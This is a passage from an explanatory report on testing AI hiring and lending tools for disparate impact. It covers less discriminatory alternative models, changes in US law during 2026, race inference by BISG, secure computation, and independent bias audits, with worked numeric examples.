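Past hiring decisions make an even weaker criterion. If a model predicts with 95% accuracy whom the chain's recruiters would have hired, that shows only that it imitates them. If the recruiters avoided people with career breaks, the model will too, and a study that uses their decisions as the criterion will count this as accurate prediction. Managers' ratings can reflect similar bias, so a careful study also uses measures that depend less on opinion, such as attendance or till errors.

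### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A justified tool can still be unlawful if the employer refuses an alternative that would serve its needs with less harm. When employers used written exams, finding an alternative could mean commissioning a new exam, but a developer can train hundreds of alternative models in a few days. It can do this by removing an input, changing the random starting point, or setting the training software to penalise differences between groups as well as errors. Many of these models will be about equally accurate but differ in their impact, because two models that are each right 82% of the time may misjudge different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

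The developer measures each variant's accuracy and impact ratio at the cutoff the employer will use, on data not used in training. It then plots each variant's accuracy against its impact ratio.

| Variant | Accuracy | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| A: the original model | 82% | 0.72 |
| B: ignores gaps in employment | 81.5% | 0.86 |
| C: heavily penalises group differences in training | 79% | 0.93 |
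| D: uses a different random starting point | 81% | 0.70 |

Nobody has a reason to choose D, since A is better on both measures. Choosing among A, B and C means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a higher ratio, which can't be determined from the plot.

### When an alternative is "equally effective"

B is half a percentage point less accurate than A. For example, suppose the test data cover 2,000 past and present shop workers, half of them women, and 500 of the workers turned out to be good at the job. Each model selects its top 500.

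| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers among the 500 selected | 320 | 315 |
| Men selected | 291 | 269 |
| Women selected | 209 | 231 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The chain would have 22 more women, 22 fewer men and five fewer good workers among 500. The difference of five good workers may be due to chance. If A alone is right about 105 people and B alone is right about 95, two equally accurate models would show a gap at least this large nearly half the time. At the same rate of disagreement, the chain would need about 15,000 records for a half-point gap to be statistically significant.

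The legal answer depends on how much loss the employer has to accept. Under the Guidelines, an employer with two "substantially equally valid" procedures should use the one with less adverse impact, and B would probably qualify. The Office of Legal Counsel says the plaintiff must prove that the alternative works just as well, with cost taken into account, and that the employer's own assessment prevails if the point is reasonably debatable. B would probably fail this stricter test, because the chain could point to the five good workers and the cost of changing models.

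The Office adds the words "equally effective" in square brackets when it quotes this part of Title VII, which does not contain them. They come from a 1988 opinion that only four justices joined, and the Court repeated them in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* in 1989. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it told courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. A plaintiff could therefore argue for a looser standard than "equally effective", but would still have to prove that the alternative meets the employer's needs.

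The results on 2,000 records don't establish whether B is worse than A or just as good, so the plaintiff and the chain can each fairly say that the other's position is unproven. In court this uncertainty helps the chain. Before launch, B looks like the better choice because it loses little or no accuracy and removes most of the disparity. European employers face a similar question because they must show that a practice is necessary, which is hard to do for A if B serves the same aim about as well.

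### Whether companies must search, and how far searching can go

A rejected applicant has neither the model nor the training data, so only the company can realistically carry out this search. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues for this reason that the law should require companies to search before they deploy a model. The Guidelines already contain a weaker version of this duty, under which an employer that conducts a validation study should investigate suitable alternatives as part of it.

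The main objection is that a search has no natural end, because a plaintiff's expert can always train one more variant, however many the developer has tried. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examine this problem formally in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). They conclude that no purely quantitative definition of a less discriminatory model will work and that the legal test has to be whether a search was reasonable. They also find mathematical and computational limits on what a search can achieve, but they consider these limits weak.

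The mathematical limit seldom matters, as the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants shows. With 60 qualified people in one group and 30 in the other, an impact ratio of 0.8 required at least 18 wrong decisions out of 200, so no model that is more than 91% accurate can reach that ratio on these applicants. A model with 82% accuracy, however, makes 36 errors, and equal selection rates require only 30. A less accurate tool leaves more room in principle to redistribute its errors, but it is much harder to find a model that does so for people whose performance is not yet known.

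Gains found by comparing many models can vanish on new data, because the best measured result is partly due to chance. Suppose a developer trains 200 variants that all have a true impact ratio of 0.75, and chance scatters their measured ratios independently with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of the 200 will typically show about 0.86. The developer picks it, reports an improvement, and sees the ratio return to about 0.75 among next year's applicants. The developer can guard against this by setting aside separate data until it has chosen a model, then testing only that model on it. The same problem affects plaintiffs. If their expert finds an alternative by comparing many models on last year's applicants, that doesn't show the alternative would have done better for anyone else.

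A search for less discriminatory alternatives can be conclusive when the model is simple. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for linear credit models that either finds a less discriminatory model or certifies that none exists within set limits on performance. No comparable guarantee is practical for a large neural network.

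### Lending and the 2026 credit rule

Lenders have searched for less discriminatory models more systematically than employers have. A lender's fair-lending team typically checks that a credit model uses no protected characteristic or close substitute for one, and compares approval rates and prices across groups, often using estimates of borrowers' race. If the team finds a gap, it trains alternative models and compares how well they predict default. In its *Supervisory Highlights* of January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, described how its examiners used open-source software to look for alternatives to credit card lenders' scoring models.

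Lenders and reviewers also disagree about how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the lending platform Upstart under an agreement with advocacy groups. When the firm ended its work in 2024, the two still disagreed about whether a less discriminatory model performed well enough to adopt.

The CFPB has since abandoned the legal theory behind these searches. On 22 April 2026 it published a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on 21 July and removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, the main federal regulation on credit discrimination, where it had been since 1977. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports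 that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The CFPB argues, in part, that the Supreme Court has never held that every anti-discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the new reading contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the change.

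The Act protects a lender that follows the CFPB's rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Mortgage lenders have more reason to keep testing, because in 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate statute that the rule does not alter.

### Measuring, choosing and adjusting

A company that corrects a disparity has to use information about groups, and US law treats the possible uses differently.

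| Use of group data | Example | Legal position in US employment |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Calculating the impact ratio for women | Generally lawful; some state and city rules require it |
| Choosing among models | Adopting B for all applicants, partly because its ratio is higher | Disputed |
| Adjusting by group | Adding three points to every woman's score, or giving women a lower cutoff | Forbidden for employment tests |

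The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to alter test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise change test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the chain lowered the cutoff from 75 to 72 for women only, a woman with 73 points would advance and a man with 73 would not. Model B gives a man and a woman the same score if they submit the same CV. Using a model that takes sex as an input and applies a different formula to women amounts to adjustment, even if nobody changes the scores afterwards.

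Choosing among models is harder to classify, because the model applies the same rules to everyone but the company picked it with groups in mind. The closest Supreme Court case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white firefighters had outperformed others, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that it would have been liable. But the majority also wrote that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A vendor that compares models before launch is in a stronger position under *Ricci* than an employer that switches models after seeing who would get the jobs.

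The federal Office of Legal Counsel now sets a different limit, regarding even a neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas applies a similar test to companies' use of demographic data. In an interview for NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), she said that for such use to be unlawful, "all it has to do is motivate — in whole or in part" a decision. On that view, the chain could break the law by choosing B because more women would advance.

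That position is hard to reconcile with Title VII, which can make an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. An employer can't adopt such an alternative without comparing the effects on groups. The Office still recognizes this liability when the alternative is equally effective, so it can hardly treat every such comparison as unlawful. The chain can lower its risk by recording a job-related reason for its choice, such as a finding that employment gaps did not predict performance.

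Employers that go further and favour a group have also lost some protection. In June 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, effective 6 July. Employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The Supreme Court decisions that allow limited affirmative action plans still stand, and the law firm Seyfarth thinks very few employers had relied on the guidelines.

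### The case against the EEOC's approach

The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the principle that the Constitution forbids the government both to discriminate by race and to push private companies into doing so. Almost any selection method affects some groups more than others. If each disparity exposes an employer to a lawsuit that it can win only with an expensive study, the employer's safest course is to equalize results across groups. It may choose people by race, or discard a fair exam as New Haven did. Those who lose a promotion as a result suffer the discrimination that Title VII was meant to prevent.

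The Guidelines strengthen this argument because they require so much documentation. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items that an employer has to document for a criterion-related study, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity. The Guidelines don't require validation where there is no adverse impact, but an employer has to analyse its results by group to find out whether there is any. The Supreme Court warned in its 2015 housing case that liability based only on a statistical disparity could lead companies to adopt racial quotas and would raise serious constitutional questions.

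The Office therefore reads Title VII as a way to expose likely intentional discrimination, and proposes three limits on liability.

| Issue | Under the Guidelines | Under the June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the disparity | If the whole process has an adverse impact, the employer examines its parts | The plaintiff must prove that a specific practice caused the disparity |
| Justification | The employer normally validates the procedure | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose; common tests are presumptively job-related |
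| Alternatives | The employer investigates them during validation | The plaintiff must prove that one is equally effective and has less impact |

The second row matters most for the retail chain. If the presumption covers an AI scoring tool as it covers aptitude tests, the chain could defend the tool without checking whether high scorers make better shop workers.

### Replies to the opinion

On 1 July 2026 Burrows, former chair Jenny Yang and other former EEOC officials issued a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that does not mention motive. They add that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and that the majority resolved the conflict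 between the two kinds of discrimination without narrowing disparate impact. The Office correctly replies that the majority expressly left the constitutional question open.

The former officials also say that the Office offers no evidence that the law pressures employers into race-based decisions. *Ricci* is at least one example, but New Haven lost that case, so existing law already punished the conduct that worries the Office. An employer with a disparity can also respond lawfully by validating the test or dropping it. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, makes this point in its explainer *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026), noting that the law forbids only unjustified practices and that removing one helps everybody it excluded. If an employer stops rejecting people with poor credit histories, applicants of every race benefit.

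*Griggs* is the hardest case for the opinion. The Office lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices it presumes to be job-related, which closely resemble the two requirements that Duke Power lost over. The Office answers that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent and ruled against it anyway. When Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, it placed the burden of proving business necessity on the employer, which fits poorly with a presumption in the employer's favour.

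The constitutional argument is stronger than the reading of the statute. The current Supreme Court is sceptical of race-conscious measures, and Crowell & Moring expects employers to raise the Office's arguments in court (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The former officials fear that employers will take the opinion as permission to use AI tools that nobody has validated. They call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers.

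### What has changed and what has not

The opinion changes the position of federal agencies. It does not amend a statute or overrule a court.

| Source of legal risk | Effect of the opinion of 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| EEOC guidance and enforcement | The EEOC is expected to follow the opinion |
| Text of Title VII and Supreme Court precedent | No change |
| Lawsuits by applicants and employees | No change in the right to sue; employers can borrow the opinion's arguments |
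| State and local discrimination law | No change |
| Age discrimination claims, as in *Mobley v. Workday* | The opinion expressly leaves them aside |

Courts do not have to agree with the Office. The National Women's Law Center cites a March 2026 decision in which a federal court in California rejected the Office's interpretation of a different statute, on the CFPB's funding. The practical change is still large, because the EEOC investigates complaints that individuals could not afford to pursue. Its new enforcement plan reduces reliance on disparate impact as far as possible, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026). In December 2026 the agency voted 2–1 to stop collecting the annual workforce data that had helped it decide which employers to investigate.

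The EEOC is moving to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, but the last reported step is the White House review that Law360 covered in October 2026. One rule would rescind the interpretive parts, including the instructions for validation. A separate proposal, which has to go through public comment, would end the duty to keep records of selection procedures and their impact. The first rule would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines, according to the EEOC's description in The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The Labor and Justice Departments adopted the Guidelines jointly with the EEOC in 1978.

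Withdrawal would leave employers with the same liability but no official method for defending themselves. Courts may keep using the validation principles because these also rest on Supreme Court precedent and decades of research. The National Law Review therefore warns employers not to discard their validation records, which they may need for a defence the statute still provides.

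## Testing without data on protected characteristics

To calculate an impact ratio, a tester must know which group each applicant belongs to, and companies often don't. Suppose the retail chain's application form collects only a name, an address and a work history. The chain can count how many applicants its tool selected, but not how many of them were Black or disabled. It can ask applicants which groups they belong to, estimate this from data it already holds, or test the tool on other people, but each method can produce a misleading ratio.

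### Missing, withheld and restricted data

Data on protected characteristics are missing when nobody asked for them, as happened when some employers chose not to let pymetrics collect race. They are withheld when a company asked but the applicant declined to answer, perhaps fearing that the answer would count against them. They are legally restricted when the law forbids a company to collect or use them, or allows it only for certain purposes. For example, US credit law generally bars lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, but makes an exception for lenders that want to test their own decisions.

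Companies can collect missing data on protected characteristics by adding a question to the application form. However, some people may decline to answer, and asking may be unlawful where the data are restricted.

Some companies also avoid data they could lawfully hold. An article by advisers who audit AI systems, published by the privacy association IAPP, describes clients whose data scientists and lawyers were deadlocked over how to test for bias. Privacy rules require companies to collect no more data than they need, and some clients had applied this so strictly that they couldn't check whether their model worked at all. The article also cites Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, who noted that few lenders use the self-testing exception. She suspected they feared the data would encourage claims of bias, and argued that regulators should treat self-testing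 as a sign of good faith.

### What each option costs

| Option | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | A survey, secure storage and some of the applicants' trust | People who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Inference from names and addresses | Little, because the statistics are public | Wrong labels; little use for disability |
| Test panel | Recruiting and paying participants | Participants may differ from real applicants |
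| Synthetic data | Developers' time | The groups differ only in ways the tester built in |
| Trusted third party | An outside organisation and a data agreement | Applicants must trust that organisation |
| Secure computation | Months of engineering, usually with a third party as well | It still depends on voluntary answers |

IAPP says a company can also buy the data from brokers, but must then check whether its own privacy policies and the source's terms allow this use.

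Self-report gives the most reliable label for each person who answers, but who answers depends partly on when the company asks. Applicants who get the question with the application form may worry that recruiters will see their reply. If the company waits until it has announced its decisions, the applicants it rejected have little reason to answer.

Suppose the tool selects 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 450 of 1,000 from group B, a ratio of 0.75. Afterwards, half of the selected applicants and a fifth of the rejected ones in each group state which group they belong to. The chain then has answers from 380 people in group A, of whom it selected 300, and from 335 in group B, of whom it selected 225. Among these people, the selection rates are 79% and 67%, a ratio of 0.85. The tool seems to pass the four-fifths rule even though both groups were equally willing to answer.

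The chain can correct this because it knows how many people it selected and rejected in total. It counts each selected respondent twice and each rejected one five times, which restores the true rates of 60% and 45%. But the correction fails if willingness to answer also depends on the group. If only a tenth of group B's rejected applicants answered, the same method would put group B's selection rate slightly above group A's, and the chain could not detect the mistake from its own records.

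### Inferring race from names and addresses

American lenders often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census statistics on surnames with statistics on where people live:

P(r | s, g) = [P(r | s) × P(g | r)] ÷ Σₖ [P(k | s) × P(g | k)]

The result is the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to racial or ethnic group r. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. The denominator adds up the same product for every group k, so the probabilities sum to 1.

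Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. An applicant with this surname lives in an area with 30 of every million Black Americans and 5 of every million white Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.4 × 30 = 12 for Black and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 12 ÷ (12 + 3), or 80%. If the two area figures were swapped, the probability would be 10%.

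The formula assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. It also works poorly for people whose surnames don't match their background, such as a white woman who has taken a Mexican American husband's surname. Surnames and neighbourhoods indicate little about gender, although IAPP states that the method infers that too.

The method gained authority in consumer finance because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau endorsed it and published its own code. The endorsement matters less now that the agency has stopped looking for disparate impact. Insurers also need such a method because they seldom ask customers about race. In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a rule under which life insurers would test their underwriting with a version that also uses first names.

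A tester can assign each person to the most likely group or count them in fractions, for instance as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. Counting in fractions avoids false certainty but can hide a disparity. Suppose 100 applicants each have an 80% probability of being Black, and 80 of them are. The tool selects 40 of the 80 Black applicants (50%) and 16 of the 20 white applicants (80%). The tester does not know which applicants are in which group, so fractional counting gives both groups the overall selection rate of 56%.

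### How wrong labels change an impact ratio

Mislabelling mixes the groups, which usually makes them look more alike. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with true selection rates of 60% and 45%. The labels are 80% accurate, and the errors are unrelated to who was selected. The 100 people labelled A then include 80 members of A and 20 members of B.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Selection rate |
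|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in A | 60 | – | 60% |
| Truly in B | – | 45 | 45% |
| Labelled A | 48 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 57% |
| Labelled B | 12 of 20 | 36 of 80 | 48% |

The true impact ratio is 0.75, but the tester calculates 48 ÷ 57, or 0.84, so the tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule when it fails.

The effect is stronger for a small group. If group A has 900 applicants and group B has 100, the people labelled B will include 80 members of B and 180 members of A, which raises the observed ratio to 0.93. Wrong labels also make a real gap harder to distinguish from chance. With two groups of equal size, the true gap of 15 percentage points becomes statistically significant at about 85 applicants per group, while the observed gap of 9 points needs about 240.

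A tester who knows how accurate the labels are can correct for this. With equal groups and 80% accuracy, the observed gap is 60% of the true one, so dividing the observed 9 points by 0.6 gives the true gap of 15. Measuring the accuracy requires some applicants whose group is certain, so even a company that relies on inference should ask a sample of people which group they belong to.

The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome, and there is good reason to doubt this when testers infer group membership from addresses. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 people in each group, so there is no disparity, but it favours applicants from wealthy areas where mostly group A lives. Members of group B in those areas are more likely than other members of B to be selected and to be mislabelled as A. In poorer areas, members of A are more likely to be rejected and to be mislabelled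 as B. The labels are still 80% accurate, with 200 errors in each group. If the tool selected 150 of the 200 mislabelled members of B and only 50 of the 200 mislabelled members of A, the measured selection rates would be 60% for A and 40% for B, a ratio of 0.67, and a tool that should pass would appear to fail.

### Test panels and synthetic applicants

A company can avoid labelling its applicants by paying a panel of several hundred people who have stated their race, age or disability to complete the application, then comparing their scores. This method suits characteristics that are hard to infer, and participants can agree freely because no job depends on it. It works well for testing whether an AI system that scores recorded interviews gives lower scores to people with a speech impairment.

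But results from a panel may not hold for real applicants. The people who apply for a warehouse job in Leeds may differ in age, education and experience from those who sign up for paid tests, and the pymetrics study showed how much adverse impact can vary from one position to another. The chain can test the tool on a panel before launch, but it still needs results for its own applicants afterwards.

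Synthetic data are invented records. A tester might generate 10,000 CVs, change only the first name from male to female, and see whether the scores change. This isolates the effect of the name. The test will miss a tool that penalises career breaks, unless the tester gives the invented women more career breaks than the invented men. The tester would need real data to know how many more.

Synthetic records are better suited to checking the software that measures fairness. He et al., who developed the fairness-monitoring system for a European job platform, generated up to 10,000 candidates at a time with penalties for women and older people. They confirmed that their encrypted calculation gave the same fairness metrics as an unencrypted one.

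### What EU law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and health, unless an exception applies. Health data includes much of what an employer might record about disability. Sex and age are not special categories, so the chain's European shops can use them in tests under the ordinary privacy rules. The ban also covers ethnicity estimated from names, because the European Court of Justice has held that it applies to data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly.

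Explicit consent is an exception, but employers can't easily rely on it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considers consent unlikely to be freely given where one side has much more power, and a job applicant may feel unable to refuse.

The AI Act therefore has its own exception. It originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to developers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The extension covers deployers because, according to the preamble, their actions can cause bias too. Under the adopted text, developers of high-risk systems "may exceptionally process special categories of personal data" to the extent "strictly necessary to ensure bias detection and correction". The exception already applies, so that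 developers can prepare for the high-risk duties that start in December 2027.

A company that uses the exception must meet six conditions:

1. It cannot do the job effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data".
2. It limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. It controls and documents access, and admits only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality.
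4. The data "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

When the Omnibus was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the exception strictly necessary, clearly limited and well safeguarded, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict standard. Under that text, the extension to deployers and other systems "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) makes the same point.

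Some of the conditions are hard to reconcile with ordinary testing practice. Read literally, the fourth stops the chain from giving its data to an outside auditor. Under the fifth, the chain can't recalculate a ratio that an authority questions two years later, so it should at least keep the totals for each group.

It is also unclear how far the exception covers a tool already in use. He and colleagues read the original version as limited to the data used for training, validation and testing, and read the proposed extension the same way. On that reading, a company that wants to monitor a tool's decisions about real applicants has to rely on the GDPR alone. Deployers can reasonably disagree, based on the adopted wording. The paragraph on developers of high-risk systems refers to the Act's rules on datasets, but the paragraph on deployers doesn't, and it mentions cases "where data outputs influence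 inputs for future operations". Deployers also don't usually train systems, so an exception confined to training data would be of little use to them. The retail chain may therefore have more freedom to monitor the tool with sensitive data than the vendor that built it.

### Secure computation on a hiring platform

A company can also run the test without seeing the sensitive data. Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure pay gaps across employers that keep their payrolls confidential. He et al., whose team included computer scientists, lawyers and staff from a job platform, designed a version for hiring.

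After the hiring decision, the platform sends each candidate to a page run by a trusted third party, such as a research centre or a non-profit organisation, where they can choose to state their ethnicity or another characteristic. The third party converts the answer into a numeric code and uses a random number to split it into two shares. If the code for a group is 2 and the random number is 5,417, the employer receives 5,419 and the third party keeps −5,417. The shares add up to 2, but neither reveals the group on its own. The third party then deletes the original answer.

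| Party | What it holds | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Applications, the tool's scores, hiring outcomes and one share of each answer | What any candidate answered, or whether they answered |
| Trusted third party | The answers until it has split them, then the other share | Scores and hiring outcomes |
| Developer | The results that the employer reports | Anything about individual candidates |

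To calculate a group's selection rate, the software checks whether each candidate's hidden sum equals the group's code, without revealing the sum. It counts the matches and how many of them the employer selected, then releases only the rate. Candidates who decline get a dummy code of −1, which the software leaves out. The employer receives a share for every candidate, so it can't tell who declined.

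The platform ran the calculation on 1,778,532 applications that 687,638 candidates made to 8,429 job offers between January and June 2024. The calculation took about 46 minutes. A data scientist built the system in roughly five months with help from colleagues, and most of the work went into joining databases and designing the dashboard rather than into encryption.

The harder parts of the design remain untested. The platform used only age and gender, which candidates had already given it, and acted as the third party itself. The pilot therefore can't show how many candidates would disclose their ethnicity to an outside body. The platform also put everyone over 37 in one age group, so it could not have detected a tool that treated 40-year-olds well and 60-year-olds badly.

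The legal argument depends on consent. He and colleagues think candidates can give it freely if the third party is independent, the employer takes no part in collecting the data, the request comes after the result, and refusing has no consequences. They leave open who may act as a third party and how often to monitor, and would like EU guidance on both. Asking after the result also risks the distortion in the earlier self-report example. They acknowledge that nobody knows how a rejection affects people's willingness to answer.

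The privacy guarantee holds only if both organisations follow the procedure and don't combine their shares, and candidates have to trust the third party to delete their answers. The published rates can also reveal which group a candidate belongs to. If only one candidate in a group answered and the group's selection rate for that job is 100%, an employer that hired one person knows that person belongs to the group. A minimum group size prevents this and also excludes ratios that are mostly noise.

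Staff found the results hard to interpret because there were several metrics for several groups at the job, job title and company levels. The platform couldn't use the system for automatic alerts because the team found no threshold that was legally sound across jobs. Secure computation solves a data access problem, but the company still has to decide how large a gap between groups is too large.

### The end of federal workforce reports

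American employers have held data on race and sex partly because the government made them report it. Since 1966, private companies with at least 100 employees have had to file the EEO-1, an annual count of their workers by job category, race or ethnicity, and sex. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1, along with similar reports from unions, public employers and schools. The change would affect about 110,000 private employers. The agency confirmed the end of the EEO-1 in a two-to-one vote on 8 December, NPR reported.

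The EEOC argues that collecting racial data from every large employer, without any allegation against them, may violate the Constitution. It also thinks the reports give employers a reason to hire by race to avoid an investigation, and that other employers may wrongly conclude from balanced figures that they have not discriminated. The agency would save about $3.9 million a year on the EEO-1 and can still demand data from a company under investigation.

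Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted no, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" and that discrimination would become harder to prove. Former EEOC general counsel Karla Gilbride told NPR that the reports let investigators see quickly which employers to look at. The EEOC is right that data requested in an investigation fit the allegation better. But such a request comes after someone has complained, and people rejected by software often have no reason to suspect discrimination.

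The agency's criticism of the categories applies to private testing too. Comparing Asian with white workers can't show that an employer treats Koreans better than Indians. The definitions have also changed. Some of the EEOC's instructions from 1973 and 1974 counted people of Southeast Asian origin as white, and those from 1978 counted them as Asian or Pacific Islander. Until 2005 the agency preferred employers to judge race by sight, which is also a form of inference. A tester who compares ratios across decades may therefore be measuring changes in how workers were classified.

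An impact ratio is calculated from selection rates, which require data on applicants. The EEO-1 report counted only employees, so ending it does not remove the data needed for the ratio. For example, if 30% of the retail chain's staff are women, its tool may have favoured women in an applicant pool that was 20% female or rejected them disproportionately from one that was 50% female. Ending the report could still considerably reduce applicant data indirectly, because an employer that no longer has to classify its staff may also stop asking applicants for the same information. Some state duties will remain, such as California's requirement that large private employers report pay data by race, ethnicity and sex each year.

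For hiring tools, the EEOC's separate proposal to end the record-keeping duty in the Uniform Guidelines matters more. Without that duty, a company could lawfully use a screening tool for years without keeping the data needed to calculate its impact ratio, unless state or local law requires those records.

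## Independent bias audits and New York City's record

A company can run all the tests described so far itself, but outsiders then have to trust its choice of data and its account of the results. An independent audit should give them more reason to trust the results. New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits for commercial AI systems. Research on what employers have since published suggests that an outside auditor may add little when the employer decides whether it needs an audit and which data the auditor sees.

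### Internal, commissioned and independent reviews

In an internal review, a company's own staff test the system. They know the software and can get the data easily, but they work for the people who want to launch the system. In a customer-commissioned review, an outside firm examines whatever its customer, usually the vendor or the employer, asks it to. Pymetrics arranged something similar when it funded outside researchers to inspect seven of its models. In an independent audit, an outside examiner with no stake in the result tests the system.

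Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, classify reviews by conflict of interest. They count a review by outside contractors as internal unless strong safeguards prevent such conflicts. They consider an auditor with those safeguards independent even if the audited company pays the fee, as in financial auditing. Possible safeguards include forbidding auditors to sell the client other services, making auditors liable for false assurance and having the government choose them. All six researchers are affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that conducts audits under New York's law, so they have both practical experience of these audits and a commercial interest in how audits are defined.

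Journalists also test systems without the company's cooperation, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. These investigations can expose serious faults, but Lam and colleagues don't count them as audits because the investigators lack adequate access to the system.

### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", modelled on financial audits. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published rules and gives an opinion that investors can use without seeing the company's records. A criterion auditor checks an AI system against a list of conditions that together amount to compliance with a particular law or standard. Each condition must be specific enough for the auditor to decide from evidence whether the company meets it. For example, the auditor could check whether "the company calculated an impact ratio for every required group", but "the tool is fair" would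 be too vague.

The criteria must be public, the auditors must be trained and accredited, and at least some results must be published. The auditor must also reach a conclusion, such as pass or fail, while a risk assessment can end with a list of risks. Suppose the retail chain commissions such an audit of its CV-scoring tool.

| Stage | What the auditor does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Establishes which version of the tool the chain uses, for which jobs and with which cutoff | The chain leaves out the job with the worst results |
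| Criteria | Turns the law into conditions that evidence can confirm or refute | A condition covers less than the law does |
| Access | Agrees with the chain and the vendor on what to examine | The vendor refuses, citing trade secrets |
| Data | Compares the applicant file with the chain's recruitment records | The file omits 2,500 of 12,000 applications |
| Analysis | Calculates selection rates and impact ratios, or checks the chain's own calculations | Pooled figures hide a disparity in one job |
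| Opinion | Decides whether the chain meets each condition | The evidence is too thin to support an opinion |
| Report | Publishes the criteria, the results and their limits | The chain quotes only the favourable part |

An auditor can run the tests directly or verify tests that the company has run. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on verification. It is cheaper for companies with their own testing teams, and it spares auditors from judging their own work. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Verification depends heavily on the criteria the auditor checks against. If a company picks a flattering sample and does the arithmetic correctly, it will pass an audit that verifies only the arithmetic.

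### What an auditor can conclude with different access

The auditor's access limits what the opinion can cover.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, such as totals for each group | Whether the reported ratios follow from the totals | Whether the totals are right, and what happened in each job |
| Applicant records as well | Ratios by job and at the actual cutoff; how many applicants have no recorded group | Why the groups' scores differ |
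| Access to the model as well | Whether changing one detail of a CV changes the score; which inputs cause a gap | How recruiters use the scores, and whether a court would accept the gap |

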